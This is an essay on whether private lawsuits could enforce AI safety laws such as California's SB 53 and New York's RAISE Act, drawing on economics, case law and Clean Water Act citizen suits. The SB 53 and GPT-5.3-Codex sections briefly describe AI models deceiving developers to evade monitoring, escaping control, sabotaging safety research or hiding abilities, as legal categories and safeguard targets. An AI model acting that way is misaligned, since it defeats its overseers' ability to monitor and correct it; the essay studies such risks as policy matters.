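# Who would sue? The economics of private enforcement of AI safety law

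## When a private lawsuit pays

Private enforcement means that private people or groups, rather than a government agency, bring the cases that enforce a legal duty. It is common in American law. Private parties sue over breaches of contract, and they also bring many of the cases under antitrust, securities and environmental statutes. AI safety law is newer and still consists of a handful of rules. These require developers, for instance, to publish a safety plan, follow it, describe it truthfully, report incidents, take reasonable care and not punish staff who raise concerns. Courts act on breaches of these duties only when someone files a case, so each duty depends in practice on who would file one.

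Suppose a developer has promised in its published plan to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and then releases one without the tests. A government agency, such as a state attorney general's office, is the obvious candidate to sue. Its lawyers are paid whether or not they bring the case, and it can pursue a breach that hurt nobody, but it has a fixed budget and many other laws to enforce. A person injured by the model has a stronger motive, but there is no such person if the model does no damage. An advocacy group may care a great deal but have no injury of its own and little money. An employee may know about the skipped tests months before any outsider, but may lose a career by acting on it. Shareholders have a case if the company misled them about its testing and the share price fell when the truth came out. A law firm may also look for breaches itself, find a client, and work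 for a share of whatever the case brings in.

### Getting into court

Some statutes leave enforcement to the state alone. Others contain a private right of action, which lets private parties sue over a breach. Lawyers call someone who uses that right to enforce the law for the public a "private attorney general".

In federal court the plaintiff also needs standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. According to FindLaw's *Article III Standing Requirements*, the plaintiff must have a concrete injury, past or future, that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that the court can do something to redress. The injury requirement became harder to meet after the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged consumers as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent only some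 of those files to businesses. A jury awarded damages to the whole group, but the justices held, five to four, that a breach of the statute without real harm did not give a plaintiff standing. *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that some members of the group had standing but most did not.

This is a serious obstacle to suits over skipped tests. Someone whose only complaint is that an untested model exists would probably fail in federal court, even if Congress had given everyone the right to sue. State courts set their own standing rules. The Class Defense Blog's *The Courts of Appeals' Rigorous Application of TransUnion's Standing Analysis* (2022), written from the defendants' side, notes that many follow the federal rule and some do not. It advises defendants to press the TransUnion reasoning even in the looser states, because that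 reasoning rests partly on the President's constitutional power to enforce the law. That argument concerns federal claims, so it would mostly not apply to claims under a state safety law in those states' courts.

### Paying the lawyers

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. A fee-shifting rule makes a losing defendant pay the winning plaintiff's lawyers. In 1975, as Berkovitz recounts in *A Summary of Issues Involving Attorneys Fees in Civil Rights Cases*, the Supreme Court ruled in a case between a pipeline company and the Wilderness Society that federal courts could award fees to a private attorney general, meaning a plaintiff who enforces the law on the public's behalf, only where Congress had specifically authorized it. Congress responded the following year with a fee statute for civil rights cases.

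A contingency fee is an agreement between a lawyer and client that gives the lawyer a share of the money if the client wins and nothing if the client loses. In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court described the lawyer's risk as the inverse of the client's chance of winning, so if the client has an 80% chance of winning, the lawyer has a 20% chance of working for free.

Even a generous share won't make a lawsuit worthwhile when each victim has lost very little. A class action deals with this by joining many people with the same claim in one suit, with the lawyers normally paid from the common recovery. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) uses the example of price-fixing, where a conspiracy may take a few dollars from each of a million buyers, none of whom would hire a lawyer over so little. Landes and Posner saw the class action as handing the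 buyers' claims to the class lawyer, whose stake is large enough to justify the work. They also saw that the lawyer may accept a settlement with a large fee and little for the buyers, none of whom has enough at stake to object.

### The filing condition

These pieces fit into one line. A private case pays, on average, when

p × (s × R + F) > C

Here p is the chance of winning, R is the award or penalty, s is the share of R that the plaintiff's side keeps, F is the legal fees the court orders the defendant to pay, and C is the cost of bringing the case. In one example, a case costs $400,000 to bring, and the court would award a winning plaintiff exactly that amount in fees.

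| What a win brings | Chance of winning | Expected receipts | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees only | 50% | $200,000 | –$200,000 |
| Fees only | 95% | $380,000 | –$20,000 |
| Fees and a quarter of a $1 million penalty | 50% | $325,000 | –$75,000 |
| Fees and a quarter of a $4 million penalty | 50% | $700,000 | +$300,000 |

Fee-shifting covers a plaintiff's legal costs only if the plaintiff wins. Nothing covers the costs of a loss, so even a near-certain case loses money on average in the second row. The two lower rows describe the same breach with the same evidence. With even odds of winning and a quarter share of the penalty, someone suing for money would expect a profit only if the penalty exceeded $1.6 million.

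Courts could close the gap by raising the fee to reflect the risk. In the example, a lawyer with even odds would need $800,000 for a win, twice the cost of the case. The lawyers in *Dague*, who had won under two federal environmental statutes, asked for such an increase, and the Supreme Court refused. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Burlington, City of v. Dague* (1992), lawyers for citizens who sue under federal environmental laws cannot collect more than the "lodestar" (reasonable hours multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate) for taking a case on contingency.

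Yet groups do bring cases for fees alone, partly because F is based on market rates, while C is what the case costs the group. In *Blum v. Stenson* (1984), the Legal Aid Society of New York, a nonprofit, had won a class action over the way the state cut off people's Medicaid. It asked for about $79,000 for some 809 hours of work by three lawyers, each with a year and a half of practice when the case began, plus a 50% bonus. New York wanted fees based on what the work had cost. The federal government wanted that rule for nonprofits only. It complained that market rates gave them an "unjustified windfall or subsidy", since those rates include a profit and overheads that a legal aid office may not have. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Congress had chosen market rates for private and nonprofit lawyers alike. It struck out the bonus because it found no support for it in the record.

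Lower courts have extended this principle. A federal appeals ruling, published on Justia, allows lawyers who usually charge reduced rates to serve the public to seek the full market rate from a losing defendant. An eleven-year tenants' case in the District of Columbia ended with a nonprofit's fee award based on a standard schedule of rates, according to Legal Aid DC's *Legal Aid Prevails in Important Attorneys' Fees Appeal*. If a case costs a group $200,000 and winning would bring a $400,000 fee award, the group breaks even on fees alone at a 50% chance of winning and makes $40,000 on average at 60%. Relying on fees alone is therefore feasible mainly for organizations with cheap lawyers and strong cases.

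The condition is only a rule of thumb for people who need to cover their costs. An advocacy group may accept a loss to establish a precedent. For an employee, C includes the possible loss of the job. A small firm may turn down a case that would be profitable on average because it could not survive a single $400,000 loss. Some plaintiffs also file suits that would lose money at trial, hoping the defendant will pay to be rid of them. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* treats these "negative value suits" as an extension of the basic theory.

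### Would more lawsuits be better?

A legislature can make the condition hold for almost any duty by raising R, s or F. Economists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether it should.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes letting private firms investigate and prosecute offenses, including crimes, and keep the fines. A firm that lost a case would pay the defendant's legal costs. The concern was bribery. An official on a salary gains nothing from a $1 million fine and may well take $50,000 to forget about it. A private enforcer who keeps the whole fine would want $1 million, so the bribe would punish the offender as much as the fine. In the terms used above, s rises to one, F drops to zero and losing becomes more expensive. With a $1 million fine and costs of $400,000 on each side, the enforcer loses $100,000 on average with a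 50% chance of winning and gains $40,000 with a 60% chance, so the scheme screens out weak cases.

Private enforcement prevents bribery only while the reward equals the fine. Garoupa and Klerman show in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that when the enforcer receives less than the fine, the enforcer and the offender both gain from a quiet deal. They test their model on England between 1200 and 1900, where the Crown and Parliament tried many versions of the system. In the last row of the table, a winning plaintiff keeps $1 million of a $4 million penalty, so a private payment of $2 million would leave both parties better off and the state with nothing. The bribe works if only one potential enforcer knows of the offense, but it is futile if many know, because another can still sue. Anyone can see that a safety plan is missing, so bribing one plaintiff would not prevent a lawsuit, but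 a bribe could hide test results that only one employee has seen.

Landes and Posner criticized the proposal on different grounds. Catching offenders is expensive, so a sensible government catches few and fines them heavily. If an offense does $10,000 of harm, a $10,000 fine with certain detection and a $1 million fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance of detection impose the same average loss on the offender, but the second costs far less to enforce. A public agency can hold detection at one in a hundred. In the model, though, the $1 million fine attracts private enforcers until an average conviction costs as much as the fine brings in. By then they are catching far more than one in a hundred offenders, and the money the high fine would have saved is spent on detection. A monopoly enforcer would catch fewer, because it would take into account that catching more offenders leaves fewer to pursue,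 but it would still catch too many.

Landes and Posner acknowledge that this result depends on private and public enforcers having the same costs, on fines costing nothing to collect, and on a comparison with an ideal agency, so little follows about any actual one. The effect also disappears when finding the offender takes no effort. The victim of a car accident usually knows who the other driver was, so a large award does not lead to more searching. This is why, they argue, the law leaves accidents and contracts to private plaintiffs and burglary to the state. The same reasoning applies to people injured by a chatbot, who know which product they were using.

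Their argument about discretion seems to me more relevant to safety rules. Almost every rule forbids some conduct that its drafters did not mean to forbid. Agencies overlook such conduct, as building inspectors do with provisions that would stop all construction, but a private enforcer sues whenever it expects to profit. Landes and Posner thought that private antitrust plaintiffs had already won large sums in cases contrary to the purpose of the law. A loosely worded safety plan would give private plaintiffs similar opportunities. Landes and Posner also conceded that agencies can abuse their discretion, citing the harsher enforcement of tax law against a governing party's opponents.

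Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that the over-enforcement result reverses when the harm is large. Suppose a violation is worth $900,000 to each of many companies, and none of them can pay a fine above $1 million. Deterring them all takes a 90% chance of punishment. But if nobody violates the rule, enforcers paid from fines have no income. They will therefore stop well short of that level, however efficient they are, while a government can run its agency at a loss because the prevented harm is worth more than the cost. Polinsky assumes that everyone has the same wealth and cares only about average gains and losses, which describes AI companies poorly, but the central point does not depend on those assumptions. Enforcers paid from penalties are poorly suited to enforcing duties meant to prevent rare disasters, since success brings them no revenue and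 the harm could exceed anything a developer is able to pay.

As a partial remedy, Polinsky proposes paying competing private enforcers an amount different from the fine, which can produce the best outcome where they are cheaper than the government. For a large harm, this payment could exceed the fine. Garoupa and Klerman warn that an enforcer can then profit by paying someone to commit the offense.

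Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, gives the most general account of why people bring too many or too few lawsuits. Plaintiffs ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which pushes toward too many suits. They also ignore how their suits affect the care that defendants take, which pushes toward too few. Suppose a company must pay for an accident that no precaution could have prevented. The victim sues for $1 million and both sides spend $400,000 on lawyers, but the suit makes future accidents no less likely. Now suppose that a $50,000 test would prevent a $300,000 harm, but suing would cost the victim $400,000. The company skips the test because it knows the victim won't sue. If suing cost less than the harm, the company would run the test and prevent the harm, so no suit would be needed.

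The model assumes that defendants foresee lawsuits and adjust their precautions to them. When they do not, because managers discount a remote claim or an insurer pays it, much of the benefit in the second example is lost. The theory also does not give the direction of the error in any particular field, which depends on how much safer defendants become for each additional suit. Researchers have to measure that law by law.

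## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: safety duties that only the state can enforce

California and New York each have a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, and both leave nearly all enforcement to state officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

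### What California requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Several duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table sorts the act's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), into the six duties that a safety law might impose.

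| Duty | What SB 53 requires | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | Large developers publish a safety framework. All frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model. | Attorney general |
| Adherence duty | Large developers follow their own framework. | Attorney general |
| Truthfulness duty | Frontier developers make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones make none about their compliance with the framework. | Attorney general |
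| Reporting duty | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. | Attorney general |
| Care duty | Nothing | Injured people, under general injury law |
| Non-retaliation duty | Frontier developers do not punish or silence safety staff who report dangers or violations. | The employee |

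The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The company sets these policies itself and can change them later, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason.

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which is narrowly defined as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

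The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and losing control of a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Even if nobody is injured, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer may therefore not have to report an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

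No operative clause of SB 53 imposes a duty of care, although the legislature wrote in the opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The act preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence.

A large developer that breaches the publication, adherence, truthfulness or reporting duty faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that releases a frontier model without a transparency report breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

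### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that the amendments bring New York "neatly into alignment" with California. Both states' laws use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and both require a framework to cover the same list of topics.

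New York's reporting rule is stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the clock starts once the developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened, even if it is not certain. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order a developer to comply, a power that SB 53's penalty clause does not grant. The RAISE Act expressly rules out a private right of action and contains no whistleblower protection.

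The RAISE Act also creates a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, receives broad powers to write and enforce rules. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, and in the version that Gluck compared, the department can charge $1,000 for each day a company operates without one. That version also makes them share the cost of running the program. This partly solves the budget problem of public enforcement, since the supervisors' salaries do not compete with other state spending. The attorney general's lawyers, who would bring the larger cases, get no such funding.

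### The one private suit

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under SB 53 without waiting for the state. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To qualify, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating the act or creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. They must also report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. These clauses do not protect disclosures to the press.

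The rules of proof favor the employee. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. The court can issue an injunction early in the case, such as one reinstating the employee, and the company cannot suspend it by appealing. In deciding whether to grant the injunction, the judge must consider whether the punishment would discourage other staff from speaking up.

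Under SB 53, a court may award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins a whistleblower suit, but the act sets no damages and gives the employee no share of any penalty. SB 53's own clauses provide only injunctions and fees, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains, but the act adds to existing remedies without replacing them. An employee can also sue under California's general whistleblower statute, which allows damages and also protects staff who do not work on safety.

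If the employee wins, the fee award covers C in the filing condition, and other law may replace lost wages. The act offers no reward for the information itself, unlike the federal program for tips about securities fraud. A researcher who knows that the company skipped a test but has not yet been punished has no case to bring and no financial reason to report it.

### What outsiders can see

Private enforcement works best where the evidence is public. Factories and sewage plants in the United States have to file public reports of their own pollution, and environmental groups use these reports as evidence in lawsuits.

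SB 53 keeps its most useful documents confidential. Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Both are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents, as are employees' reports to the attorney general. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office "may" review their reports, whereas it must review those from developers.

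Some of this secrecy is justified. An incident report could describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, and the legislature cited threats to public safety when it created the exemption. Developers may also write more frankly when no plaintiff will read the result. But outsiders see only the framework, the transparency reports and the company's public statements, and the developer may redact the first two to protect trade secrets or security. Outsiders can notice that a document is missing, and they can sometimes detect a broken promise by comparing two published documents. They have almost no way of learning that a company failed to report an incident.

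### How the penalties shrank

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, also relied on the attorney general. Under the April 2024 draft, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that office would recover the civil penalties. Over the next 18 months, the penalties and the range of conduct the state could punish both shrank.

The final version of SB 1047 required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, and to hire outside auditors. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum for a first violation was about $10 million. Anthropic, a leading developer, had asked legislators to limit the state's power to enforce the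 law before any harm occurred, arguing that the field was too young for the state to police precautions in detail. In August 2024, legislators partly met this request by reserving these penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a small specialized model could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to low-risk uses. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left companies free to build an extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions.

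Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which dropped the care duty and concentrated on disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. SB 53 also became milder as it moved through the legislature. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines the August 2025 draft, which still included independent audits and a clause on publishing assessments of internal use. The enacted law has no audits, and summaries of those assessments go to the state in confidence. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

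The cut in the maximum penalty would have mattered even more if private plaintiffs had been able to sue. If a case costs $400,000, as in the filing condition, and a winner recovers full fees and a quarter of the penalty, then suing over one violation at the $10 million maximum would be worthwhile with a 14% chance of winning. At the $1 million maximum, the plaintiff would need a 62% chance. If the plaintiff could prove two violations at the lower maximum, the break-even chance would fall to about 44%, so the number of violations would become a major point of dispute.

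New York also narrowed its law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final law as narrower and less punitive.

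People who think the penalties are now too low point to the size of the companies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion, or Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million, the maximum penalty, in about 26 minutes. The argument is strong for a single violation, though a company may also care about publicity, subpoenas and the effect of an official finding on later lawsuits.

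### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, require special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

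OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model gave its interpretation. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures and the judgment of internal experts.

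The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

A court would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant, which a judge could largely have done from public documents. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, so OpenAI would have had a harder time than in a dispute over its public statements. If OpenAI's reading had prevailed, the court would also have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The best evidence on that was in the company's test results and its experts' notes.

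The Midas Project could not get that evidence or bring the case. It could publish its analysis, talk to reporters and urge the attorney general to act, but officials could ignore it without breaking any rule. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The public was left with an accusation and a denial, and no ruling on what the framework required. The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

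By then the Midas Project had made further accusations. In May OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations, in which it promised to place each new model in a risk tier for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports for the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older Preparedness Framework, which lacks a loss-of-control category. It again said it was confident that it had complied. This accusation looks easier to prove than the one from February, since anyone can check whether a published report contains a tier. OpenAI could still argue that it made the assessments and left them out of the reports. The dispute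 would then be over what SB 53 requires a company to summarize. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports a similar claim by the Midas Project against SpaceXAI, over missing transparency documents.

A private right of action would probably have produced a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex, but not necessarily better behavior. Companies write the promises that plaintiffs would sue over, so they might have responded with emptier frameworks. Gallagher describes an early example from Anthropic, which had a detailed voluntary policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a thinner document for legal compliance, with risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them. If such a mild threat of enforcement prompted that, the prospect of many private plaintiffs would give companies even more reason to promise little.

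Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards, just as a board outside the audited companies writes the rules for accountants. Gallagher also reports the view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst, that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength while the technology is changing so fast. The disagreement matters for private suits because a plaintiff can enforce only what the standard or the company has spelled out.

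### The European comparison

Under Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, any person or organization with grounds to believe that someone has broken the act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the type of agency that checks product safety. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant cannot force it to open a case and cannot collect damages under the act.

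The European Commission alone enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models. Companies that build products on such a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office about its developer. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. A regulator with that power needs far less help from private plaintiffs, if it is willing to use it.

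The EU AI Act does allow one form of private enforcement. Approved consumer organizations can sue on behalf of consumers, for an injunction or for compensation, because the EU added the act to the list of laws that permit such suits. These suits require harm to consumers' collective interests, so they are better suited to a faulty chatbot than to a skipped test on an unreleased model. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier for individuals to prove damages claims over AI.

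### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, and SB 53 expressly yields wherever federal law preempts it. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the proposal out of the bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

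An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. As of December 2026, no federal statute backs the order or the recommendations. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act keeps its January start date.

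A state law is easier to block when only one public official can enforce it. If a federal court barred California's attorney general from collecting SB 53's penalties, nobody else could collect them. Texas did the opposite in 2021, leaving enforcement of an abortion ban entirely to private plaintiffs, so opponents struggled to find an official they could sue to block it. Four nonprofits are already testing whether private parties can act against AI developers in California without the attorney general. Their November 2026 suit against five companies relies on a much older state statute that private plaintiffs can use (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

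## Clean Water Act citizen suits and California's Proposition 65

Environmental law has the longest record of outsiders enforcing rules against companies that did them little direct harm. The federal Clean Water Act of 1972 lets citizens sue a factory or sewage plant that discharges more pollution than its permit allows. California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, lets them sue a business that exposes people to a listed chemical without a warning. Under both laws, a plaintiff can usually prove the breach without seeing the company's private files.

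Congress did not trust the government to enforce the Clean Water Act alone, so it let citizens sue. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) quotes Senator Philip Hart's complaint that federal officials already had "forceful court remedies" against the pollution of Lake Superior and had not used them, while the public had no remedy. Supporters of citizen suits wanted to let plaintiffs keep part of the fines, but Congress left that out. Citizens who sue can recover their legal costs, and any penalties go to the U.S. Treasury. In the filing condition, s is therefore zero, so p and F alone must make a case worth filing.

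### From the permit to the courtroom

A plant that discharges waste through a pipe into a river needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or from a state agency acting in its place. The permit typically sets numerical limits, such as the amount of mercury the plant may release in a day. It also requires the plant to sample its own wastewater and file the results, often monthly, in a discharge monitoring report. A responsible official signs the report, which anyone can read, and knowingly falsifying it is a crime.

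An environmental group searches these reports for results above the limit. If it finds any, it notifies the company, the state and the EPA, then waits 60 days to give the company time to comply and the government time to take over. If the EPA or the state has already gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the violation, the group cannot bring its own case, though it can join a federal one. Otherwise, the group can ask a federal judge to order the company to comply and to impose civil penalties, which can now exceed $60,000 a day for each violation.

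Liability is strict, so the plaintiff does not have to show that the company was careless or that the pollution did damage. The judge compares the discharge the company reported with the limit in its permit. By 1987, several district courts had found companies liable solely on the data in their own monitoring reports (Thomas, *Citizen Suits and the NPDES Program*, 1987). Such a defendant can argue little except that its own report was wrong.

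With p this close to 1, fees alone can support a case brought by a nonprofit with cheap lawyers, and the pattern of suits fits this account. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun 2021) counts 784 citizen suits against polluters under the Clean Water Act and 148 under the Clean Air Act between 2001 and 2016, based on a search of a legal database. The paper calls the public monitoring data "instrumental" to enforcement of the water permits. The data probably do not explain the whole gap, since states run most of the air permitting and the large industrial plants are concentrated in a few midwestern and southeastern states.

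### Past violations and standing

The U.S. Supreme Court significantly limited these suits in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). Gwaltney, a Virginia meatpacker, had repeatedly exceeded its permit limits between 1981 and 1984. Its last reported violation came in May 1984, a few weeks before two environmental groups sued. The statute allows suits against anyone "alleged to be in violation", and the justices read the present tense literally. Citizens must allege in good faith that violations are continuing or likely to recur, and cannot sue over wholly past ones. The Court reasoned that allowing suits over wholly past violations would make the 60-day notice pointless, since its purpose is to let the company comply and avoid a suit.

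A company can therefore break its permit for years, fix the problem when a citizen group sends notice, and owe the group nothing. The river gets cleaner, but the company keeps whatever it saved in the meantime, and the group cannot recover what it spent finding the violation.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) decided who has standing to bring a citizen suit. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. After Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge held that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizen suit go ahead. The judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river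 but still imposed a penalty of $405,800.

The Supreme Court upheld the group's standing by seven votes to two. The plaintiffs had to show injury to themselves, and it was enough that members living nearby had stopped fishing, swimming and picnicking at the river because of reasonable concern about the discharges. The majority also held that a penalty helps the plaintiffs even though the money goes to the Treasury, because it deters the defendant from repeating the violation. Laidlaw had cut its mercury discharges after the suit began, and the Court held that this did not automatically end the case. So a company is usually safe if it complies before the plaintiff files, but it may still owe a penalty and fees if it complies afterward. Justice Scalia, in a dissent that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun quote, objected that such a plaintiff acts as a "self-appointed mini-EPA".

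A less famous decision, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), is closer to the AI statutes. A Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file the public reports on hazardous chemicals that a federal law required, and filed them after the environmental group gave notice that it planned to sue. Although Congress had created the right to sue and the company did not dispute that its reports were late, the Supreme Court held that the group had no standing, because a penalty paid to the Treasury for past lateness would do nothing for its members.

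### Who sues, and how often

Clean Water Act suits are less common than their reputation suggests. Gardner reports that environmental groups filed fewer than ten a year against polluters before 1980. Such suits became regular during the 1980s, after courts accepted the monitoring reports as proof. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun collect the later counts, which cover different statutes and years. James May found that between 1995 and early 2002, citizens sent the EPA an average of 650 notices and filed about 70 federal cases a year. Kristi Smith counted 287 citizen suits and 610 federal government suits under the EPA's statutes from 1995 to 2000, so citizens brought about a third of the total.

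Mark Ryan's *Clean Water Act Citizen Suits: What the Numbers Tell Us* (2017) counted 567 suits against defendants other than the federal government in Justice Department data for 2007 to 2016. Only six date from the first three years, almost certainly because the records are incomplete. The other seven years average about 80 suits each. California had 219 of the 567 suits, New Jersey had one and Michigan had none. Ryan found that virtually all ended in consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge approves and can enforce.

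Government agencies enforce the Clean Water Act far more often than citizens do, mostly without going to court. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun compare 170 citizen suits with about 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions, a ratio of 1.6%. That is probably too low, since 170 is also the number of discharge permit cases in a sample of the suits they found. Counting all 784 Clean Water Act suits they found would raise the ratio to about 7%.

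They also found that citizens mostly sue the government. Suits against private companies made up only 18% of environmental citizen suits over the 16 years, and the rest were mainly challenges to federal rules, permits and missed deadlines. This makes sense for a group with a small budget, because overturning one weak rule can change the obligations of hundreds of plants, while a suit against one plant affects that plant and perhaps a few nearby.

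The paper also describes the rates of attorney's fee awards as "low and declining", but that finding probably has little bearing on suits against polluters. The fee data Adelman and Reilly-Diakun requested concerned a law on suits against the federal government, and the Justice Department had recorded the outcome of only four of its 568 cases against private parties.

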